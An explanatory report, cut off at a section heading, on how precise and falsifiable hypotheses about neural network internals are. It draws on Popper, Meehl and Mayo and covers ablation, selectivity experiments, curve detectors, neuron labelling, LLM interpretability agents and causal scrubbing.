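# Precision and Falsifiability of Hypotheses about Neural Network Internals

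## What a hypothesis about a network's internals says, and when it takes a risk

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough, and no programmer writes the steps that lead from input to output. The people who build a network can read every weight and record every intermediate value and still be unable to explain how the network gets from a question to an answer. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode.

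A hypothesis about a network's internals is a claim about what some part of a trained network represents or computes. A researcher might propose that a certain unit in an image classifier responds to curved edges, that a handful of components in a language model find the name that completes a sentence, or that the weights of a small network carry out a particular method of addition. Such claims are harder to check than claims about outputs. A researcher can check whether a model answered "Paris" by reading the answer, but whether a unit inside the model represents Paris depends on what she means by "represents", which inputs she has tried, and how strong an effect she would accept as enough. So before asking whether such a hypothesis is true, it helps to ask what could show that it is false. That depends largely on its precision, meaning how narrowly it specifies what an observer will find.

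### The parts of a network, and how researchers interfere with them

A network consists of layers of neurons. For a given input, each neuron produces one number, its activation. It typically computes this number by taking a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer and applying a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The activations of a layer, listed in order, form a vector, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

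A direction is a fixed vector in that space. To measure how strongly a layer's activations point along it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. If a layer's three neurons have activations (2, 0, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the result is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. A single neuron is the special case where the direction has one 1 and zeros everywhere else.

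Directions matter because single neurons often make poor units of analysis. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons, one for each property. This is geometrically possible because, although a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*.

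These properties are called features, but researchers define the term differently. Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a single number computed from it, and they treat features in networks as directions. Bereska and Gavves define it as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not humans have a word for it. A direction that mixes cats with cars is a polysemantic feature under the first definition but not a feature under the second. Whether an observation refutes the claim "this direction is a feature" can therefore depend on which definition the speaker is using.

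A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network used to find such directions. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, the activation vector **h** is approximately *a*₁**d**₁ + *a*₂**d**₂ + … + *a*ₘ**d**ₘ, where the **d**s are the dictionary entries, *m* is usually much larger than the number of neurons, and nearly all the *a*s are zero for any one input. Researchers hope that the dictionary entries match the features of the original network, but this is another hypothesis about the network's internals.

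Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate vector of activations for each token position. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, combines information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to that position's vector. A small transformer may have twelve layers with twelve heads in each.

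A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. Olah and colleagues treat features as the components and the weights between them as the connections. Many of the circuits they study contain fewer than a dozen features.

Recording activations shows only that a component's activity correlates with something in the input. To test whether the rest of the network depends on that activity, researchers change it. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. These choices can give different results. Later layers may never receive a zero from that component in normal operation, and a network in an unfamiliar state can fail for reasons unrelated to the component's function. Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy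 an activation from the first run into the second, and observe the effect on the output. If the second output shifts towards the first, the copied activation carried some of the information that makes the two outputs differ.

### What a statement forbids

Discussions of refutation usually start from Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959; first published in German in 1934), which proposed that a statement belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this criterion, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" doesn't, because no weather could contradict it. Popper concluded that laws of nature inform us by ruling things out ("the more they prohibit the more they say").

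Popper used the term "potential falsifiers" for the observations that a statement rules out, and he defined the statement's empirical content as the class of all its potential falsifiers. Counting them can't show which of two statements is more falsifiable, because every empirical theory forbids infinitely many events. A theory that forbids one event also forbids that event combined with any other. Popper therefore compared the classes by inclusion. Statement A is more falsifiable than statement B if every observation that would refute B would also refute A, and some observations would refute A but not B. If neither class contains the other, the method gives no ranking.

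Popper's example is the claim that all heavenly bodies in closed orbits move in circles. It can be weakened in two ways. The first is to claim only that all planets move in circles, so that a comet on an elongated orbit no longer counts against it. Popper calls this a loss of universality. This report calls it a loss of scope, where scope is the range of inputs, models or components that a hypothesis covers. The second is to keep all the heavenly bodies but claim only that they move in ellipses, which is a loss of precision. Because a circle is a special kind of ellipse, anything that refutes the ellipse claim also refutes the circle claim, but not the reverse. The weakest claim, that all planets move in ellipses, follows from each of the others. But "all planets move in circles" and "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses" can't be ranked this way, because the first is more precise and the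 second has wider scope, so neither follows from the other.

Popper's second measure is how much data a refutation needs. Three points fix a circle, so it takes at least four observations of a planet's position to refute the claim that its orbit is circular. Five points fix an ellipse, so refuting the claim that the orbit is elliptical takes at least six. In general, the more adjustable quantities a hypothesis contains, the more measurements are needed to refute it. Popper thought that Kepler succeeded partly because he began with circles. The circle hypothesis was easy to falsify, and once Kepler had falsified it, he could work from the way it failed.

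Whether evidence can verify or refute a statement also depends on the statement's logical form. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement. One white raven refutes it, but no number of black ones can verify it, because nobody can inspect every raven there has ever been. "There are white ravens" is an existential statement, which one white raven verifies and no failed search can refute.

Hypotheses about networks take both forms. A single head that does something else refutes "Every head in layer 5 copies names." "Some head in this model copies names" can also be refuted, because the model has a finite number of heads. If there are 144, a researcher can test each one, and if none copies names, the claim is false. Popper counted statements about a finite, listable class as singular statements for this reason, so his rule that existential statements are irrefutable does not apply here.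 It does apply when the claim ranges over something that nobody can list. The 144 heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ different subsets, so no search will refute the claim that some set of heads carries out a task. Similarly, a layer's activation space contains infinitely many directions, so no number of failed searches can refute the claim that one of them represents truthfulness.

Popper's remedy was to embed the existential claim in a theory with more content. Chemists looked in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, while they had little more to go on than the claim that it existed. They found it after Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties. Similarly, a claim about a direction becomes testable once researchers specify the direction, or at least the procedure that should find it and what should happen when they change the activations along it.

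### Risk and severity

A falsifiable hypothesis can still take very little risk. The claim that a neuron's average activation differs between pictures of dogs and pictures of cats rules out only exact equality, so almost any neuron would pass the test. The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that much of his own discipline relied on predictions of this sort. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) complained that theories in the "soft" areas of psychology are neither refuted nor built upon, and that people eventually lose interest in them. He partly blamed the habit of testing a theory by refuting the null hypothesis, which usually states that there is no difference between two groups. The null hypothesis is nearly always false anyway, so refuting it does little to support whatever theory predicted a difference.

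Meehl wanted risky predictions, meaning ones that would probably fail if the hypothesis were false. He illustrated the idea with an imaginary theory of the weather. If the theory predicts that it will rain sometime next April, and it does, nobody is impressed. Correctly predicting more rain in April than in May is no more impressive, however small the p-value. A correct forecast of exactly seven rainy days might get people's attention, though they could still attribute it to luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation if the theory correctly identifies which seven days, because there are 2,035,800 ways to choose seven days out of thirty. If it also predicts the rainfall in inches for each of those days to within a reasonable tolerance, it starts to look like a good theory.

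As Meehl points out, one need not be a follower of Popper to accept this. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a theory *T* after an observation *O* as P(*T* | *O*) = P(*O* | *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*O*). A prediction is risky when P(*O*), the probability of the observation whether or not the theory is true, is small. Dividing by a smaller number raises the theory's probability more. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), Meehl restated this as a principle named after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, that a theory earns credit by predicting what would otherwise be a "damn strange coincidence". Near misses can also earn credit. A forecast of 1.7 inches is strictly false if the actual figure is 1.9, but the close match is still hard to explain if the theory is entirely wrong.

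A failed prediction does not automatically refute the hypothesis, because the prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, for example about the measuring instrument, and on the experimenter having set up the conditions as described. The failure shows only that at least one of the hypothesis, the assumptions and the description of the conditions is false. Meehl imagines a study of whether social fear affects visual perception, in which the psychologist selects shy subjects by questionnaire and instructs an assistant to make them anxious. If no effect appears, the theory may be wrong, but it may also be that the questionnaire does not measure shyness or that the assistant forgot her instructions.

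Meehl thought physicists were better placed than psychologists here, because the theory of how a cyclotron works is itself well-tested physics. Interpretability seems to fall somewhere in between. A researcher who ablates an attention head can check exactly which numbers she changed in the computer's memory. But her conclusion usually assumes that the change removed the head's contribution and had no other important effect, and that assumption needs its own tests.

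Risk also depends on how the test is run. According to Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, a hypothesis passes a severe test when the data agree with it and the test would very probably have turned up disagreement if the hypothesis were false. Her essay *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015) discusses the solar eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the sun bends passing starlight. They wanted to distinguish between three values for light that just grazes the sun: no deflection, 0.87 seconds of arc (the Newtonian value) and 1.75 (Einstein's). With a measurement error of 0.1 seconds of arc, a result near 1.75 would have been very improbable on either of the other two values. With an error of two seconds, the same result would hardly have helped distinguish the three values, even though Einstein's prediction would have been just as precise.

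*Ok, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, gives refutation a less central place. It recommends continuous model building, in which researchers build the best model they can, knowing it is imperfect, then gather data until they can build a better one. This reasonably describes much research, and Meehl himself suspected that every theory is false if taken literally. But the post also says there will be "small falsifications every step of the way", and even a small falsification requires a model specific enough for data to contradict it.

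### An invented case: the head that copies names

A made-up language model reads prompts such as "Anna phoned Tom. The parcel on the table is for" and completes 95 per cent of them with the most recent name, here Tom. A researcher suspects that one attention head, at the last position, attends to the most recent name and copies it to the output. She could state this claim in at least four ways.

| Claim | What it forbids | A result that would refute it |
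|---|---|---|
| The head "matters" | No particular measurement | None that a defender would have to accept |
| Ablating the head lowers accuracy on prompts with a name | No change, or a rise | Accuracy stays at 95 per cent |
| Ablating it lowers accuracy by 60 to 80 points | Also any drop below 60 or above 80 points | Accuracy falls to 55 per cent, a drop of 40 points |
| The same drop occurs only on prompts that contain a name | Also a drop of 60 to 80 points on prompts without a name | Accuracy on prompts such as "The opposite of hot is" falls from 90 to 20 per cent |

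The claim that an attention head matters is an existential statement, true if the head affects at least one measure of the output on at least one input. If ablating the head leaves accuracy unchanged, the head may still matter on longer prompts, for the model's confidence, or when another head is disabled. Refuting the claim would require showing that the head has no effect on any measure for any input, and nobody can finish checking that.

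The prediction "ablating the head lowers accuracy" is falsifiable, but it is a weak test, as Meehl found of similar predictions in psychology. Removing almost any part of a network is likely to disturb it a little, and with enough prompts even a fall from 95 to 94.8 per cent is statistically significant. A head that has nothing to do with names could therefore easily pass.

The numerical claim predicts that accuracy after ablation will be between 15 and 35 per cent, which rules out many results on both sides. The researcher needs a reason to exclude a larger drop, such as 90 points. For instance, a second, weaker head might also copy names and rescue some of the answers. Without such a reason, "a drop of at least 60 points" would be a less precise but more honest statement of what her hypothesis implies. The interval also doesn't make the prediction risky by itself. If ablating any other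 head in the same layer also lowers accuracy by about 70 points, a successful prediction is no evidence that this head copies names.

A test of the same claim is more severe when it uses more prompts. Suppose the true drop is 55 points, so the claim is false and the ablated model gets 40 per cent right. With 50 prompts, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, and the measured drop will be 60 points or more by chance about one time in four. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.5 points, and this happens less than one time in a thousand.

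In the last claim in the table, the word "only" rules out a drop of 60 to 80 points on prompts without a name. Without that word, the claim would predict nothing about those prompts. Including it means the hypothesis can fail if ablating this head breaks the model in general. Read literally, however, the claim still allows a drop of 50 points on prompts without a name. The researcher could rule this out by adding a ceiling, such as a drop of no more than 5 points on any set of prompts without names.

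Each claim in the table entails the one above it, so Popper's method of inclusion ranks all four. Even the strongest omits part of the original idea, which is that the head copies a name. Ablating a head that signals only that a name should come next, while a different head selects which name, could produce the same numbers. Activation patching can distinguish the two cases. The researcher runs the model on "Anna phoned Maria. The parcel on the table is for", takes the head's activation at the last position, and inserts it into the run that ends with Tom. The answer should change to Maria if the head copies the most recent name, but remain Tom if it only signals that a name is due.

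A result puts a hypothesis at risk only if the researcher settled the wording before she looked at the result. Popper held that a severe test needs a system definite enough for everyone to recognise a new assumption as a change to it. If a researcher predicted a drop of 60 to 80 points, measured 45, and now speaks of "a substantial drop", she has a different hypothesis from the one she tested. The problem of hedging is how to tell whether such a change is a fair correction or an evasion.

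### Small circuits and edited weights

Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that some real hypotheses about internals can meet this standard. At the time, the field had no agreed way of judging results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks for interpretability methods, and others wanted studies with human users. Olah and colleagues proposed natural science as a third model, in which researchers investigate a network much as they would an organism, and their claims about it have to be falsifiable. They thought robustly true statements about a whole network were very hard to make, so they proposed studying very small parts of it. They called circuits "very much falsifiable" because someone who understands a circuit "should be able to predict what will change if you edit the weights".

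The argument has the form Popper described. If a researcher understands the circuit, her predictions about edited weights will come true. If they don't, either she has not understood it or one of her auxiliary assumptions is wrong. But the sentence is about what a researcher could predict, and it doesn't specify how precisely. "What will change" might mean that some later neuron becomes less active, which resembles the claim that ablating the name-copying head lowers accuracy. It might also mean a specific figure for the drop in activity, on specified images, with no change on others. A researcher who edits weights can therefore choose how much risk to take by choosing how precise a prediction to make. The most intricate circuit in the essay has four layers and handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately before combining them. The essay postpones testing its account of this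 circuit with weight edits to a future article.

Olah and colleagues write that statements about circuits are much smaller in scope than statements about the model's behaviour. In Popper's example of orbits, moving from whole networks to small circuits is like replacing "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses" with "planets move in circles". Neither claim's set of possible falsifying observations includes the other's, so inclusion cannot rank the two. The precise claim about the small circuit is easier to test, but it does not entail the loose claim about the whole network. Olah and colleagues hope to recover the lost scope by breaking statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about its circuits, which they think could work with sufficient effort. That is a further hypothesis about networks, and a correct prediction about edited weights inside one circuit does not test it.

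## Selective neurons: from a vague statement to a measurable prediction

Olah and colleagues hoped to understand networks by starting with what individual neurons respond to. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also wanted falsifiable claims but doubted that single neurons were the right thing to study. A neuron is selective if its activation differs between kinds of input, for instance if it is high for pictures of dogs and low for other pictures. Such neurons are easy to find and describe. Leavitt and Morcos worried that this misleads people, because a neuron with a neat description may still contribute little to what the network does.

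### Four versions of one claim

They begin with a hypothesis they call very weak: "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function", where DNN stands for deep neural network. Because "foundation" is undefined, the opposite claim is just as vague, and no experiment could decide between the two.

The weak version of the hypothesis is that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. A network without any would refute this, but with thousands of neurons and many features to try, some neurons will favour a feature by chance. Leavitt and Morcos object that the hypothesis includes no baseline for how many to expect. It also doesn't account for the possibility that a network has selective neurons but doesn't use them.

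The average version replaces "important" with "necessary" and specifies an experiment. If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy on unseen examples, ablating selective neurons should lower that accuracy. The prediction would be false if accuracy stayed the same or rose, but it is as easy to pass as the prediction that ablating the name-copying head lowers accuracy. A drop in accuracy also would not show that the neurons mattered because of their selectivity.

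The strong version predicts that ablating a neuron selective for curves will lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. It would be wrong if ablating strongly and weakly selective neurons did equal damage, or if accuracy on round objects did not fall. It is stated alongside an alternative, that the network represents curves along a direction that combines many neurons, none of them very selective. In that case, removing the activity along that direction should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons. Stating this alternative in advance lets researchers test it, rather than only using it afterwards to explain why an ablation had no effect.

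Even the strong version is imprecise. It gives no constant of proportionality, so a drop of 0.01 points for the most selective neuron would satisfy it as well as a drop of 10. The comparison also favours the rival, because a search over all directions includes single neurons and will always find a direction at least as selective as the best neuron. A fairer test would specify how much larger the second drop should be, or compare it with the drop from removing an arbitrary direction.

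Leavitt and Morcos generally advise researchers to prefer claims about causes to claims that something exists, and to quantify those causal claims. They want researchers to be more suspicious of a picture the more convincing it feels. They had in mind saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers randomised the network's weights. They add that researchers should test whether methods meant to help people understand a network actually do so.

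### Removing selective neurons

The experiments they review mostly concern a narrower property, class selectivity. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured it with an index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for all other classes has an index of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to all classes and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

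Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In image networks that apply the same filter across the whole picture, they treated all the neurons sharing a filter as one unit. If networks depended most on their selective units, removing more selective units should do more damage. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network that sorted the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation.

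Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured selectivity for features such as curves. A neuron that detects curves would probably have a low class-selectivity index, because curves appear in pictures of almost everything. Their result counts against the claim that class-selective neurons are especially important, but it does not test Leavitt and Morcos's strong hypothesis.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, suspected that removing one neuron at a time reveals little, because other neurons may carry the same information. They ranked neurons by selectivity and similar measures and removed them cumulatively. They too found that selectivity was a poor guide to importance when they ranked all the neurons in a network together, but when they ranked each layer separately, the more selective neurons generally mattered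 more. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Neurons in later layers are more selective but also more redundant, so the pooled ranking mostly compares early layers with late ones.

The layer-by-layer result was clear in networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero, but weak in networks with another common activation function and in networks trained with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their image networks, which may be why they found no such pattern within layers. Amjad and colleagues' data also show that single ablations can be misleading. In one layer of 500 neurons, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative ones before the network lost its ability to classify, yet 100 of those were enough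 on their own for full performance.

Overall accuracy can hide an effect as well. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed the ten units most informative about a given type of scene from one layer of the network AlexNet. According to Amjad and colleagues, the network's probability of detecting that type of scene fell by more than 40 per cent on average. Overall accuracy can stay the same even then, because accuracy on other classes rises. A test of the average hypothesis would miss this effect because it measures only overall accuracy. A test of the strong hypothesis would examine the affected pictures, although Zhou and colleagues found that the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit was selective for.

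The best-known selective neuron in a language model is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found in 2017 in a network trained to predict text. Its activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest ablated it in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). Leavitt and Morcos co-wrote three later papers that describe the result differently. In one 2020 paper they call the effects on performance "equivocal", and in another they write that ablation had "minimal impact" on the network's ability to detect sentiment. In the third, from 2023, the phrase is "mixed effects". A minimal effect would be evidence that the network doesn't need the neuron, but a mixed effect would not settle whether it does. Without the size of the drop in performance, a reader cannot tell which claim the experiment supports.

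### Training a network to avoid selectivity

Ablation could not settle whether networks need selectivity, even with better statistics. If ten neurons carry the same information, removing any one of them has no effect, even though the network may depend on that information. If removing a neuron does damage, this shows only that this particular network learned to rely on it. A network trained without selective neurons might have learned another solution that works equally well. The strong hypothesis has the same limitation, since both of its experiments are ablations.

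Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore intervened during training. Training minimises a number called the loss, which normally measures classification error. They added a second term:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

When α is negative, training penalizes selective units. Accuracy should then fall if networks need selectivity, rise if selectivity is harmful, and stay the same if it is irrelevant.

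In ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, penalising selectivity with α = −1 reduced its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. An index of 0.35 means a unit is about twice as active for its favourite class as for the rest, and 0.22 means it is about one and a half times as active. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without a penalty. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy increasingly. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10, lost only about 2 per cent of its accuracy when selectivity fell to a twentieth of its usual level. Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent.

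The penalty might have shifted selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons instead of reducing it. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity had not simply shifted. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so the result doesn't rule out a shift there.

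They concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for image classification. Three years later, they and others qualified this conclusion in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023). In a 50-layer network, selectivity in the early and intermediate layers rose sharply during the first pass through the training data and soon subsided. A strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) clearly lowered accuracy when applied from the start, but did little harm when it began one pass later. A penalty of α = −1 made little difference even when applied from the start.

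The narrower claim that networks need class selectivity only at the start of training predicts that delaying the penalty by one pass will rescue the network. The original claim did not predict this, and the prediction could have failed. The explanation is less certain than the result. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four passes also did damage. Ranadive and colleagues infer that networks learn roughly the right amount of selectivity by themselves. Another possibility is that strong interference of any kind is harmful at that stage.

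### Curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, each of which they took to detect curves at a particular orientation. This is a riskier claim about single neurons because it implies several predictions that could fail. If someone rotates a picture of a curve, a neuron that responded to it should stop responding, and another of the ten should respond instead. Artificially drawn curves should activate the neurons even though they look nothing like the training photographs. Pictures without curves should not activate them strongly.

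The claim also implies that a neuron detecting an arc should receive positive weights from earlier neurons that detect short pieces of that arc in the right places, and negative weights from those that detect pieces at conflicting orientations. Cammarata and colleagues worked out this arrangement, then set weights by hand to follow it, without training. The resulting neurons also detected curves.

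Building a working replacement is a harder test than predicting that some neuron will become less active. If the researchers had misunderstood an essential step, the hand-written circuit would probably have failed. The trained network may still use those neurons for something else as well. Researchers can test this by replacing the original weights with the hand-written ones. The resulting loss of accuracy shows how much the explanation leaves out.

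### Labels in words

Researchers can draw a curve and vary its angle, but for most neurons and features in language models they have only a label in words, such as "discussions of neuroscience". The label is often based on the inputs that produce the highest activations, which can be unrepresentative. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to random static. A program that constructs the ideal input for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

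In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) derived numerical predictions from labels. They showed GPT-4 passages with a neuron's activation on each token and had it write a label for the neuron. Given only the label and text without the activations, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token. They scored each label based on the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so a useless label scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Of the 307,200 neurons they labelled in the language model GPT-2 XL, just over 1,000 had labels that scored at least 0.8.

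Predictions made from a label can correlate well with a neuron's activations and still be wrong on many individual inputs. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied a stricter test to the same labels: whether a neuron activates on all and only the inputs that mention the concept, and whether changing its activation affects how the model handles that concept. Even the labels with the highest scores had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind.

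The two halves of "all and only" have separate names in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present when the feature is active. Sensitivity is the probability that the feature is active when the concept is present. (In medicine, "specificity" means something else, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.)

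Suppose a feature is active on 100 out of 10,000 texts, and three researchers propose different labels for it.

| Label | Texts that fit the label | Of these, texts with the feature active | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain surgery | 80 | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| Medicine | 2,000 | 95 | 95% | 4.75% |
| Any text | 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 1% |

"Brain surgery" does not cover 40 of the 100 texts that activate the feature, while "medicine" leaves out only 5. But the feature is inactive on the great majority of texts about medicine. "Any text" covers all 100 but does not help predict when the feature is active, since it gives only the overall rate of 1 per cent. If a simulator predicted 1 for every text that fits the label and 0 for the rest, and the feature's activation were also either 1 or 0, the correlation between predicted and actual activations would be 0.67 for "brain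 surgery" and only 0.19 for "medicine".

Broadening a feature's label from "brain surgery" to "medicine" therefore weakens the claim that the text fits the label whenever the feature is active, because more texts now fit. It also strengthens the converse claim, that the feature is active whenever the text fits the label, because the feature must now be active on 2,000 texts instead of 80. A researcher who looks only at texts where the feature is active tests only the first claim, so she can make any label look better by broadening it.

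Anthropic's researchers tested the second claim on features that a sparse autoencoder had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. They had a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of four concepts, and they spot-checked the ratings by hand. One concept, the Golden Gate Bridge, was too rare to study. The features for the other three (brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions) did not activate on most of the relevant passages. For example, the brain-sciences feature did not activate on a passage about how scar tissue stops nerve fibres from growing, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had rated 10 out of 10 for relevance. Other features in the dictionary activated on more of the relevant passages, but some were less specific to the concept.

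The researchers concluded that people should speak more cautiously about what a feature represents. They also suggested that several features might together represent a broad concept. Unless someone specifies which features belong to the group, that suggestion is as hard to refute as the claim that some set of attention heads carries out a task. But the researchers made it testable by proposing that a group of interpretable features should account for every clear instance of the concept. They reported that they could not yet show this.

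### Agents that test their own labels

Researchers have begun to use language models both to propose labels and to try to refute them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyVE, an agent that observes a component, proposes what it does, then designs and runs an intervention to test the proposal. If the result refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, up to three times. The paper tests HyVE on 163 components of 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, so the correct answer for every component is known. Human judges also rated a sample of the agent's experimental plans from 0 to 2 on whether each plan would actually test the hypothesis.

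| Model running the agent | Correct category | Quality of description | Correct task | Code ran without error | Soundness of plan (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The agent did better at choosing which of five broad categories a component belongs to than at describing what the component does in its particular task. Choosing a category is also easier, because 72 of the 163 components are in the category "mapper" and an agent that always gave that answer would score 0.44.

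The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and more often made mistakes when testing those hypotheses. In one network that detects spam keywords, the agent proposed that a component gathers information from earlier words. It planned to disturb the component and expected performance to drop, which would happen whether or not the component gathers anything. The agent planned a better test for a network that computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It had proposed that a component marks each "x", so it planned to swap the component's activations between "x" and other letters, and predicted that the output would change as if the letters themselves had been swapped.

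A correct answer does not show that an agent tested anything. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, but intervened on only 15 of the networks. In four cases it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

The ranking changed on an ordinary language model. Khan and colleagues applied HyVE to ten components of Llama-3-8B that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 described six. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best descriptions on the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component's correlation with the answer as evidence that the component helped produce the answer.

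If HyVE finds no supported hypothesis in three attempts, it keeps the latest one as a "tentative explanation" and uses it in its final description. A tentative explanation may therefore be one that the agent's own experiment contradicted, or one it never tested because its code crashed. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers, who could then tell these two cases apart.

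## Induction and bracket matching: turning a hypothesis into permitted swaps

The agent that Khan and colleagues tested had to invent an experiment for each hypothesis, and it sometimes chose one that a false hypothesis would also pass. Human researchers also choose their own experiments. In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed deriving the experiment from the hypothesis instead, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. Their method relies on the fact that a hypothesis about what a network uses also implies what it ignores. For example, if a component registers only whether a number is greater than 3, researchers should be able to run the network on 5, swap in the activation that the component produced for 8, and find that the network performs as well as before.

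### From a hypothesis to an experiment

Chan and colleagues call this method causal scrubbing. Researchers first choose the behaviour they want to explain, usually the network's low average loss on some dataset. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer, so confident mistakes produce a high loss.

They then draw two diagrams. One shows the network's computation, with boxes for components and arrows for the activations that pass between them. The other shows the proposed explanation, with boxes for simple quantities such as "is the first number greater than 3?". They match each box in the explanation to a box in the network, and every arrow in the explanation must have a counterpart in the network. Any unmatched component is, according to the hypothesis, unimportant.

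The hypothesis now permits two kinds of swap. Researchers may replace a matched component's activation with its activation on any input that gives the corresponding quantity the same value. They may replace an unmatched component's activation with its activation on any input.

The algorithm makes many of these swaps at once, working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random. Its correct answer is the one used to compute the loss.
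2. For each matched component that feeds into the output, draw a new input that agrees with the reference input on the quantity that the component supposedly represents.
3. Repeat this for the components that feed into that component, now requiring agreement with the new input, and continue back to the start of the network.
4. Wherever unmatched components feed into a matched one, take all their activations from a single random input.
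5. Run the network on this patchwork, record the loss, and average over many reference inputs.

Chan and colleagues swap in activations from real inputs rather than zeros or averages, because people who call a component unimportant usually mean that its activation carries no relevant information about the current input.

They report the result as a percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_scrubbed) / (L_baseline − L_network)

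L_network is the loss of the unmodified network, and L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps. L_baseline is the loss when nothing is supposed to matter, for example after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. A score of 100 per cent means that the swaps did not increase the loss on average. The score can exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero, and Chan and colleagues treat it as an aid to comparison that has little meaning as a fraction.

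### Three random bits

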